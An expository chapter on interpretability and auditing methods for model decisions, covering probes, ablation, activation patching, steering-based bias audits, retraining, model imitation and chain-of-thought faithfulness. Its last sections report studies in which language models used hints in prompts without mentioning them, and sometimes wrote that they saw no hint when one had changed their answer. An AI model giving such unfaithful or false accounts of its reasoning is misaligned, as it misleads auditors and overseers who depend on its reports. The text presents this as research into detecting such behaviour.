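Removing these features didn't make the model honest. In a run with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing more features didn't always have a larger effect. Removing 96 of the features on both lists flipped 31% of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the later ones pushed the answer the other way. These results come from one layer of one model doing one task.

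Tiwari and colleagues left a second kind of probe out of the main study because versions with similar accuracy relied on different features. They trained several versions with different penalties on large weights, and all were at least 98% accurate on the training data. About 23 of the 30 most important features stayed the same when they added a mild penalty, but only about four did under the strongest penalty. Researchers who used different penalties and each published only one list could give convincing but different accounts of how the model recognises truth. Removing each set of features and rerunning the model would at least show which sets affect its answers.

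Another way to read activations is to ask a language model about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained "oracles", models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, such as whether a statement is true. After training on about a million examples with known answers, the oracles could reveal some secrets that researchers had trained into other models. But Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that the oracles' answers often contain made-up details or are too vague to check. An oracle may also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, which adds nothing to reading the text. Bauer and colleagues reduced these problems with better training data, and suggest asking the same question repeatedly and keeping only the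 answers that recur. They recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model changed its approach while reasoning. Like a probe, an oracle can't show whether the model uses the information found in its activations.

### Removing a component

Researchers can ablate a whole component, such as a neuron or an attention layer, as well as a direction. They replace the component's output with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its output for some other input. If the model's answer changes, the answer depended on the component's original output. Zeros are the simplest choice, but the component may never produce them in normal use, so some of the change may come from giving later layers inputs they don't normally receive.

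A component may be important even if ablating it barely changes the model's answer. McGrath and colleagues tested a language model with seven billion weights on factual prompts, such as what sport Honus Wagner plays. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since ablation might also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 increased layer 20's contribution, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less.

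For example, suppose three components contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a logit, for a total of 4. When a researcher ablates the first component, the second's contribution rises to 3.5 and the third's rises to 0. The logit falls by only 0.5, to 3.5, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the first component hardly matters. Testing Model B's redundant inputs one at a time can lead to the same mistake.

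The compensation is usually partial, and McGrath and colleagues note that ablation does reduce the logit on average. Researchers can also look for the backups and disable them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for components that grow in importance after an ablation. To check a suspected backup, it holds that component at a fixed value and measures how much more of the behaviour disappears. Its predictions of which components were backups correlated positively with this measure in 11 of 12 tests. But finding every backup may be difficult. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports a case where the thousand most responsive neurons in the last layer accounted for only about half of that layer's total change.

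Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components described as backups are counterweights. On their account, these components always push against a signal and so push less hard when it weakens, rather than switching on when something fails. Ablating an earlier component once can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the later component's contribution will rise.

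They therefore weakened the signal by degrees. They gave four open models pairs of true and false statements and adjusted the neurons that carried most of the verdict. On their scale, λ = 1 leaves a neuron at its normal value, λ = 0 sets it midway between its values for the two statements, and λ = −1 gives it the other statement's value. A later component that responds in proportion should follow a straight line:

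contribution = own + γλ

If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes −1 in the normal model, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2 after a full swap. The contribution of a backup that switches on would instead stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values fairly well, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit too. They chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may be different elsewhere in the models.

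### Copying activations from one run into another

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies a component's activation from one run into the other. This extends the paired-input test to the model's internal activity. If the inputs differ only in income, any difference between the copied activation and the one it replaces must be due to income.

Suppose a bank's language model reads an applicant's letter, and we measure its output as the logit for "approve" minus the logit for "refuse". The output is 4 when the letter states a high income and −2 when it states a low one. The researcher runs the low-income letter again with one component's activation copied from the high-income run, and the output rises to 1. The component has restored this share of the difference:

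(patched − low)/(high − low) = (1 − (−2))/(4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 50%

The model now approves the low-income letter. Another component might restore 80%, bringing the total above 100%, because the same information can pass through one component on its way to the other.

The result can also depend on which run receives the copy. If two components both respond to income and either is enough for approval, copying either one from the approved run into the refused run restores 100% of the difference. Copying either one from the refused run into the approved run changes nothing, because the other component still produces approval. Patching in both directions is therefore worthwhile.

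Published shares are not always comparable, because researchers divide by different quantities. Ahmad and colleagues measured the margins by which Llama-3-8B-Instruct favored "True" for true statements and "False" for false ones. The two margins summed to 7.78. When the researchers swapped the activation of a single neuron between the statements in each pair, the sum fell to 3.67. They divide the fall of 4.11 by 7.78 and report that the neuron accounts for about 53% of the effect. But swapping every activation would reverse both answers and take the sum to −7.78, a fall of 15.56. The formula in the loan example therefore gives the neuron a share of 4.11/15.56, or about 26%, which is still remarkable for one neuron.

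### Pathways that the model doesn't normally use

A researcher may copy only the part of a component's output that lies along one direction, hoping to isolate a single concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can produce an effect through a normally inactive pathway.

The paper illustrates the problem with a network of three internal units. In a version with simple numbers, the first and third units copy the input and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, and the first unit is not connected to it. An input of 1 gives the units (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3. The researcher then runs the network on 1 and copies from the run on 3 only the part of the units' activity along the direction that raises the first two units equally. The units become (2, 1, 1), and the output is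 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

The patch produced exactly the output for the other input, even though the network reads its input from the third unit, which the patch didn't touch. The researcher may therefore wrongly conclude that the network reads its input from the patched direction. The two runs differ along that direction only because of the first unit, which doesn't affect the output. The patch turned that difference into activity in the second unit, which no real input activates.

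The paper recommends removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patching again. Here that leaves only the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears, showing that it was an illusion. If the effect had survived, that would have been evidence that it was real. A researcher can also patch the whole component. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a task in which a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Patching an illusory direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the entire MLP, which contains that direction, didn't reduce it (the figure was −8%).

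*Whose Effect Is It?* also reports a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful. It adds that even the direction the earlier researchers accepted as genuine had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place, so a mismatch is a reason for suspicion rather than proof. Even an edit of normal size can activate a dormant pathway. A pathway that no real input activates doesn't show what the model relies on, so patching whole components with activations from real inputs is usually the safer test.

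### Changing gender and race inside the model

Steering changes a model's activations without copying them from a second run. Researchers find a direction for a concept, often by subtracting the average activation for one group of texts from the average for another. They then add a multiple of that direction to the model's activations while it processes an input. An auditor can use this to change how the model represents an applicant's gender without choosing which words to edit.

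Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, compared altering a model's activations with changing its input text. They derived a gender direction from sentences full of gender stereotypes and a race direction from texts in African American and mainstream white dialects of English. After removing explicit mentions of gender or race from each test input, they set the model's activation for that input to a neutral point along the direction. They then moved the activation by λ times the direction, for eleven values of λ from −1 to 1, and fitted a straight line to the model's outputs, using its slope as their measure of bias.

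In one task, four models judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were bad credit risks. Negative numbers in the table mean that the model was less likely to call women bad risks than men, in percentage points:

| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered names | Steering, first direction | Steering, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
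| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

The second direction came from a different set of texts. An auditor who changed only the stated gender would have found almost no bias in Llama, but steering suggested a substantial bias. Inserting names that are almost exclusively male or female had a similar effect. Because this is an ordinary paired input test, it confirms that real inputs can produce the disparity, so it isn't just an artefact of steering. The effect depends on using names this extreme, though. When the researchers included all names that are at least 90% male or female, Llama's figure shrank from −4.26 to −1.26.

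The sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable. The slope gives the change for one unit of λ, but going from the masculine end to the feminine end takes two units. How much one unit changes the activations also depends on how the researchers scaled the direction.

In another task, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant on the basis of a single quotation. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points, but when only the dialect of the quotation changed, the difference was no more than 3 points either way. Steering towards the Black end of the race direction, by contrast, raised convictions in every model. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, had a slope of 19.66 points with one race direction and 4.62 with another.

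Cyberey and colleagues see it as an advantage of steering that the two directions never disagreed about which group a model favoured. This agreement is useful, but it doesn't prove that steering measured the effect of race better than the text did. Different cues for the same group can produce different results, and a court whose files state race would get the result for an explicit statement. The dialect texts may also differ in formality, so a direction based on them could represent formality as well as race.

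The researchers tested whether steering disturbs other factors in the credit task. They estimated how much of the variation in the models' predictions came from each of the most important financial variables, such as credit history, before and after changing gender. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, stating gender by up to 0.02, and inserting names by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that the gender direction didn't interfere much with the financial information. But the test covers only variables on the form, so it can't detect whether the direction also includes another concept, such as social class.

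Steering revealed little bias in simulated university admissions and medical questions, where most models' results differed by less than one point between groups under either method. Cyberey and colleagues assume that a single direction can represent each concept, though they cite evidence that some concepts need more than one.

### Hiring decisions in realistic contexts

Neutralising a concept inside a model can also test whether that concept causes a known disparity. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. They signalled race and gender through names and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added details of a company's name, location and culture, the gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview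 rates rose from 2% to 11%, in favour of Black applicants.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6% to 9% in the same direction when the prompt described Meta. The researchers suspected that the company's language about diversity was the cause, but the gap stayed about the same when they deleted that language. Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female applicants.

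For the open models, Karvonen and Marks found race and gender directions from a separate set of short invented scenarios. They then set every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint. If activations for one group average 2 along the race direction and those for the other average 6, then b is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves to 4, and nothing else about it changes. The researchers did this at every token and every layer. The gaps usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%, which is strong evidence that the gaps depended on something represented along these directions.

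The models may be relying on something broader than race. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The researchers acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region. Neutralising the race and gender directions greatly reduced this gap too, although the researchers hadn't used colleges to find those directions. This makes race a more likely explanation than prestige, but it doesn't rule out other associations that the names and colleges share.

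The intervention could also have reduced the gaps by damaging the models, so the researchers checked for side effects. In settings where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models. In earlier trials, setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. An analyst who tried only that version could easily have mistaken this large effect for evidence about how the models used race.

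Karvonen and Marks couldn't run the same test on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because the weights of those models are private. They showed that changing the name changed these models' decisions, but couldn't tell whether a similar internal direction was responsible.

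## Retraining and rebuilding the model

The methods described so far examine a finished model. An investigator who has the training code and data can also change how the model is made, train it again and compare the results. If she has only the model's outputs, she can train an imitation and study that instead. Either way, she studies a different model from the one that made the decisions, so she has to work out what she can infer about the original.

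### Dropping an input

The simplest experiment is to delete one column from the training data, retrain, and see how much accuracy falls. Suppose Model A approves anyone with a high income and uses no other factor. An investigator deletes income and retrains the model, treating its original decisions as the right answers. The new model has only the postcode left, so it approves everyone in a high postcode, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. She might wrongly conclude that income played a small part in the original decisions.

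Shuffling a column and running the same model again gives very different numbers:

| | Rise in error after shuffling the column | Rise in error after dropping it and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, income | 50 points | 10 points |
| Model A, postcode | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, income | 25 points | 5 points |
| Model B, postcode | 25 points | 5 points |

Retraining measures how well the other inputs can replace the missing one. If income and postcode agreed for 99 applicants in 100, dropping income would lower accuracy by only one percentage point. If they always agreed, accuracy would not fall at all, although Model A would still be the same rule.

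Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this kind of measure "algorithm reliance" because the two models share only the training algorithm. They point out that it doesn't measure how much either model relies on the input. Sometimes, though, the important question is whether a model can do well without the input. If a bank claims that it can't lend safely without asking about marital status, the right way to test this is to drop that column and retrain.

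DeGrave and colleagues' chest X-ray networks relied on the side markers, yet retraining without the markers didn't improve their results on other hospitals' X-rays. Someone who saw only the retraining result could easily have concluded that the markers never mattered.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Retraining solves one problem with shuffling and deleting inputs, which is that they make the model process data unlike any it saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem for photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. A network that had classified 76.68% of the original pictures correctly classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. When they trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, accuracy recovered to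 63.53%. More than four-fifths of the drop therefore came from the pictures' unfamiliar look, and the rest from lost information.

Researchers often test an attribution method by deleting the pixels it scores highest and checking how far accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues added retraining to this test and called the result ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They used the attribution method to score the pixels of every picture in both the training and the test set, and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. At each level they trained five networks from scratch and averaged their accuracy. A good attribution method should make accuracy fall quickly. For comparison, they also removed random pixels and pixels picked by an edge detector that doesn't use the network.

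The first test of ROAR used invented data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative inputs as the most important. Removing inputs in that order without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative inputs, 75% of the total, were gone and the test began removing informative ones.

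On real photographs, gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradient maps from many noisy copies of a picture, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which only averages the maps, did worse than a single map.

These results are weaker evidence against the low-scoring methods than they seem. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the scores, and that accuracy may stay high because the remaining pixels carry the same information as those removed. In Model A's case, if income and postcode always agreed, a method that correctly ranked income first would fail the test, because a retrained model could use the postcode instead. The researchers recommend removing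 inputs in stages and watching for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last redundant one is gone.

A high ROAR score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered attribution maps in ways that used neither the model nor the data. Such changes can't add information about the model, but they often improved the score. The researchers traced this to a bias towards blurry maps, which select solid patches of pixels. Blurry maps probably score better because a network can guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours but can't guess a whole missing patch. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several other studies that found problems with filling the gaps with a fixed value. For instance, removing exactly the pixels that show a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained network could learn to recognise.

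### Editing the training examples

The investigator can also keep every input and change the training examples. Suppose the bank trained its model on decisions by human clerks, who had approved the five low-income applicants in high postcodes. Model B fits these records perfectly. She changes those five approvals to refusals, retrains, and gets Model A. She now knows which examples made the model rely on postcode, which she couldn't have learned by testing the finished model. Obermeyer and colleagues did a similar experiment with health scores, but they changed the answer for every patient, replacing the cost of care with the number of illnesses.

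If she deletes the five examples instead, Models A and B both fit the remaining 95 perfectly. Whether she gets A, B or some third rule may depend on the random numbers that training starts from. She therefore has to train several models on the original data and several on the edited data, and check that the two groups differ by more than the models within each group do.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different factors

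To see how much luck in training can matter, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They trained five copies from scratch on the same text, then trained each copy on the rating task 20 separate times. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. All 100 versions did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's.

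The researchers then checked whether the models associated jobs with gender. They took each model's similarity score for "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking", and subtracted its score for "a doctor is walking" and "a man is walking". A model without the association should give about zero. They repeated this for many jobs and compared the results with the actual percentage of women in each one. The correlation was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy varied only from 0.960 to 0.965, but the correlation with job statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The same code and data can therefore produce models that treat gender quite differently. These correlations don't directly measure reliance, because they show how closely a model's associations follow the statistics rather than how strong the associations are.

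D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. Among the models they compared, the more accurate ones weren't noticeably less stereotyped, so a builder couldn't have found the less stereotyped ones by comparing test scores. They conclude that such a result describes one trained model, not the design or the training method. If an auditor tests a bank's model in March and the bank retrains it in April, the auditor can't assume the result still holds, even if the training data is identical.

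Fisher and colleagues turn this difficulty into a measurement. They take all the models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's, and find the lowest and highest reliance on a factor among them. They call this range model class reliance:

[lowest MR(f), highest MR(f)], over all models f with error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε

MR is usually the error after shuffling the factor divided by the error before. Model A makes no errors on its own decisions, so for the loan example we have to subtract instead. Of the 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no inputs, three match Model A on at least 95 applicants in 100: Model A itself, Model B, and a rule that requires both a high income and a high postcode. Shuffling income raises the error of these rules by 25 to 50 points, and shuffling postcode raises it by 0 to 20. So any rule this accurate must rely on income but need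 not rely on postcode. If we allow ten mistakes in 100, the rule that uses only postcode is also accurate enough, and the range for income widens to 0 to 50 points, so we can no longer conclude that the rule must rely on income.

The researchers applied the method to COMPAS, using models that predicted its violence score for 3,373 Black and white defendants. Among the models that predicted the score about as well as their reference model, shuffling race and sex together multiplied the error by between 1.00 and 1.56. Shuffling age, prior crimes and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by between 1.77 and 3.61. Every one of these models therefore relied more on age and criminal history than any of them relied on race and sex. When the researchers dropped race and sex and retrained, the error fell slightly, to 0.94 times its earlier value.

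This result is solid for models that predict COMPAS scores from these five facts. To extend it to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues must assume that at least one of their good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or their unrecorded proxies. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody can check it without access to COMPAS.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the case for studying many models but argued about how to do it. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures are unstable even when researchers compute them over a whole set of good models. ("Rashomon" refers to Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently.) *VAR* (2025), a paper on visualising such sets, warns that analysing a single model can mislead researchers about which factors matter. Fisher and colleagues left open the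 problem of how to calculate the range for neural networks. Training many copies with different seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did, gives only a sample of the possible models and may miss the extremes.

### Imitating a closed model

An outsider who can't retrain a model may still have a list of its decisions. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, use such a list to train an imitation that people can read. The imitation adds up a separate curve for each input:

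score = constant + h₁(income) + h₂(age) + …

Researchers can train a simpler model to imitate an opaque model's scores. The imitation has a curve for each input, which shows how the score changes with that input, and it can also include terms for pairs of inputs. Training brings the imitation's scores as close as possible to the original's. The researchers also train a second model of the same form on what happened later, such as who defaulted on a loan. Differences between the two suggest where the original departs from the facts. For example, the online lender Lending Club's scores appeared to take less account of the 2007–2008 housing crisis than actual defaults warranted, perhaps because the company updated its model slowly.

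The researchers checked the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. The first was a rule that estimates whether someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gives three points for one circumstance and one point for each of two others. From 126,457 stops with 40 recorded facts each, the imitation recovered the values 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other facts zero. This was an easy test, since the rule is itself a simple sum. The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data contained 16 facts about each person, and the police said the score used eight of them. The imitation's curves were flat for the other eight, including race and sex. This is better evidence, because the model trained on actual outcomes did use the facts that the score left out, so they contained information the imitation could have used.

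Imitating COMPAS worked much less well. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the imitation was typically off by about 2 points. Neither simpler nor more complex models did noticeably better, and adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues therefore suspected that ProPublica's records lacked some of the inputs COMPAS uses.

They devised a test for this, which Model A can illustrate. Suppose an investigator has postcodes, the bank's decisions and records of who repaid, but not incomes. Suppose also that people with high incomes repay and the others don't. Her imitation approves everyone in a high postcode and is wrong about ten applicants in 100. Her model of repayment also uses postcode and is wrong about the same ten. If the errors of the two models rise and fall together, the data probably lack a factor that the original uses and that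 also predicts the outcome. For COMPAS the correlation between the errors was small but clearly positive, at 0.10 to 0.13, while for the other three scores it was close to zero. The test can't detect a missing factor that is unrelated to the outcome, as eye colour would be here.

The imitation of Model A in this example reproduces 90% of the bank's decisions using a factor that the bank's model ignores, so a close match doesn't show that two models rely on the same factors. Even with incomes in the data, the imitation could turn out to be Model B, and only the few low-income applicants in high postcodes would reveal the mistake.

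An imitation deserves some trust if the investigator has all the original's inputs, if it matches the original closely on records she didn't use to train it, and if those records include enough cases where factors that usually vary together do not. Training imitations of several kinds and with several seeds also helps, because she can check whether they agree. If she can submit inputs to the original, she can do better by using the imitation only to suggest which factor to test, then changing that factor and seeing whether the original's output changes.

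### Writing one's own version

An investigator can also follow Kitchin's advice and write her own version of the system. If she rebuilds a bank's loan model, she has to decide what counts as a bad loan, how many years of records to use, and what to do with applicants who leave their income blank. The bank's programmers faced the same decisions, so she learns which questions to ask them. But her model will reflect her own decisions, which may differ from theirs.

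A rebuilt model can also show that a common way of making models is risky. For example, the shortcuts in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks are a good reason to suspect that networks other groups trained on similar data use shortcuts too. But D'Amour and colleagues found that models that differ only in their random seed can learn different shortcuts, so researchers would have to test each published network to find out which shortcuts it uses.

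## Asking the model why it decided

When a bank uses a language model to assess applicants, an investigator can ask the model why it refused one. Asking takes little effort, needs only black-box access, and can bring up factors that nobody had thought to test. But language models learn from text that people wrote, including many explanations of decisions, so they can produce a plausible reason for a refusal whether or not that reason influenced the decision.

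A chain of thought can influence the model's decision because the model writes it before answering. If the investigator asks for reasons afterwards, the explanation can't have influenced the decision. The model is answering a new question, and its input includes the decision it already made.

### Checking an explanation against an experiment

An investigator can test either kind of explanation by running an experiment to find what changed the decision, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose the bank's model reliably approves an applicant's letter when her postcode is high and refuses the same letter when it is low. If the model's explanation of the refusal mentions only her debts, it omits a factor that decided the case. Using this kind of test, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 rarely cited religion in loan decisions that religion had affected.

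The investigator should also check the explanations of decisions in which the postcode made no difference. If a model's explanations list every entry on the form, they will mention the postcode whether or not it mattered, so the investigator can't use them to tell which decisions depended on it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a faithful chain of thought requires. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 and that the perimeter is 30. Each step should matter, so replacing one with its opposite should change the answer. The answer should also depend on the steps, and the text should include every important factor. Both of these requirements fail if the prompt contains a wrong hint that the sides add up to 32 and the model copies the 32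 without mentioning the hint. Its answer then comes from the hint, which the text leaves out, and not from the geometry it wrote down.

Barez and colleagues also want the reasoning to be sound, though they accept that a model can reason badly and describe its bad reasoning correctly. Soundness seems irrelevant for our purposes, because an accurate account of a prejudiced decision would be very useful even though the reasoning it described was unsound.

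A careful reader can spot some unfaithful reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the third side of a triangle as 16, then adds up the perimeter using the correct 13 without mentioning the change. When a model leaves out a factor altogether, the text usually contains no such clue, so researchers need the experiment.

### Hints that models used without mentioning them

Many researchers supply the factor themselves by putting a hint in a multiple-choice question. Barez and colleagues describe an early example from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it led to a wrong answer, and wrote detailed arguments for that answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models' reasoning never mentioned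 the order of the options.

In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer, reveal their real reasons in that text. They put an answer in the prompt as a hint and looked at cases where the model adopted it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) adds that models sometimes wrote that they saw no hints in the question, although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

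Those models are old now, and the percentages depend on the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the test on three small open models. They recorded a model's answer to a question, say A. Then they picked another option at random, say C, and ran the model again with a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switched to C, a second language model judged whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. In other versions, they put the hinted answer in the question's metadata or marked it with black squares. In at least 80% of the switches, the chain of thought didn't mention the hint, and it almost never did when the hint was metadata or squares. The judging model agreed with the researchers' labels 80% of the time, so these figures are approximate.

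A switch is also imperfect evidence that the hint worked. Any extra sentence can change a model's answer, and a model that switches at random to one of three other options will pick the hinted one a third of the time. To estimate how many switches are accidental, a researcher can add an irrelevant sentence of similar length and count how often the answer changes.

### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

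Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test, but they argue that researchers have confused an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network's calculation is spread over a huge number of weights, so any explanation short enough to read leaves most of it out. A chain of thought might omit the professor and still describe much of what led to the answer.

Researchers replaced each explanation that had failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. The text therefore often mattered, but this is a weak defence of the explanations, because even with that combination the model gave the same answer without any of its reasoning in 40% of cases.

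Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same question 128 times and calculated the probability that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor's hint, the probability came close to 90% with 16 explanations. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and extra explanations hardly raised it for the metadata or squares hints. They conclude that many of the omissions came from compression, since the model could mention the professor given enough attempts.

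A model can be likely to mention the hint at least once in 16 attempts but unlikely to mention it in any single attempt. If it mentions the hint one time in ten, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A refused applicant gets only one letter from the bank, and at that rate nine out of ten letters would leave out the decisive factor. An investigator, though, can easily ask for dozens of explanations, collect every factor any of them mentions, and run paired input tests on the unexpected ones.

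Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a hint can influence the answer through the chain of thought without being mentioned there. The professor's opinion may lead a model to write more favourably about option C, which may then lead it to choose C. In the loan example, an applicant's religion might make the model describe her debts as alarming, and that description might lead it to refuse the loan. A reader would correctly conclude that the remarks about debt mattered, but would not know that the model would have described the same debts differently for an applicant of another religion.

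The distinction between an incomplete explanation and an unfaithful one is fair, and it matters to someone who wants to know whether the written steps affect the model's answer, but much less to someone looking for the factors behind a decision, because the missing factor is what she wanted to find. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that leaving out a factor doesn't prove that a chain of thought is unfaithful, not that chains of thought are generally faithful.

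Many researchers rely on the text anyway. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, the main method or the case for safety depended on the text describing what the model computed. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 depended on this.

### Comparing the text with internal measurements

The hint tests change the input to establish what affected an answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, September 2026) also uses measurements from inside the model. For each answer, the researchers checked whether the model used a certain strategy internally and whether its text mentioned that strategy, then counted how often the two results matched.

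In their hint task, the strategy was to use a misleading hint. The researchers ran each question with and without the hint, and labelled the model as influenced if the hinted answer became sufficiently more probable. They trained a probe to predict this label from the activations at the end of the hint. A larger language model judged whether the text credited the hint. The results, in percentages of answers, were:

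| Model | Used and credited | Used, not credited | Credited, not used | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 27.0 | 4.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.7 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.0 | 29.9 | 2.0 | 59.1 |

When the probe showed that a hint had influenced the answer, Llama's text credited the hint 28.6% of the time, and Gemma's did so 23.1% of the time. Chen, Benton and colleagues found similar shares in 2025, though with different models and hints.

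The fourth column covers a mistake that older tests mostly ignored, which is crediting the hint when it had no influence. Qwen3's answers credited the hint 12.7% of the time, and in about seven out of ten of those cases the probe found no influence. An investigator who believed these explanations would investigate a factor that had no effect. However, the study's probes were right on 83% to 91% of new cases, depending on the task and model. The apparently false explanations make up only 9% of Qwen3's answers, so many of them could be the probe's mistakes.

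Hong and colleagues summarise each table row in one score, which is 1 if text and probe always agree. They calculate the agreement separately for answers that used the hint and answers that didn't, then take the average. For Llama:

½ × [2 × 10.8/(2 × 10.8 + 27.0 + 4.6) + 2 × 57.6/(2 × 57.6 + 27.0 + 4.6)] ≈ 0.595

If Llama had credited hints just as often but at random, the same formula would give about 0.47. Its explanations therefore contain only a little information about whether it used the hint. Across all tasks and models, the scores ranged from 0.448 to 0.759.

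Another task was multiplying two-digit numbers by the school method. For 23 × 47, the model should write 23 × 7 = 161 and 23 × 40 = 920, then add them to get 1,081. To test whether it does add the two numbers, the researchers altered one of them as the model was writing. If 161 becomes 165, a model that adds will write 1,085, while one that has memorised the product may still write 1,081. The researchers used such tests to train the probe. In 23.6% of Qwen3's answers, the written sum was correct but the probe indicated that the model had got its result another way.

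For questions such as who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, the model's text often named the spouse, Justin Bieber, when the probe couldn't find him in the activations. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reached the answer by a shortcut. They may be right, but the probe looked at only two places in the text, and a model can use a name it has already written. The multiplication result is more convincing because it comes from tests of whether changing a number altered the sum.

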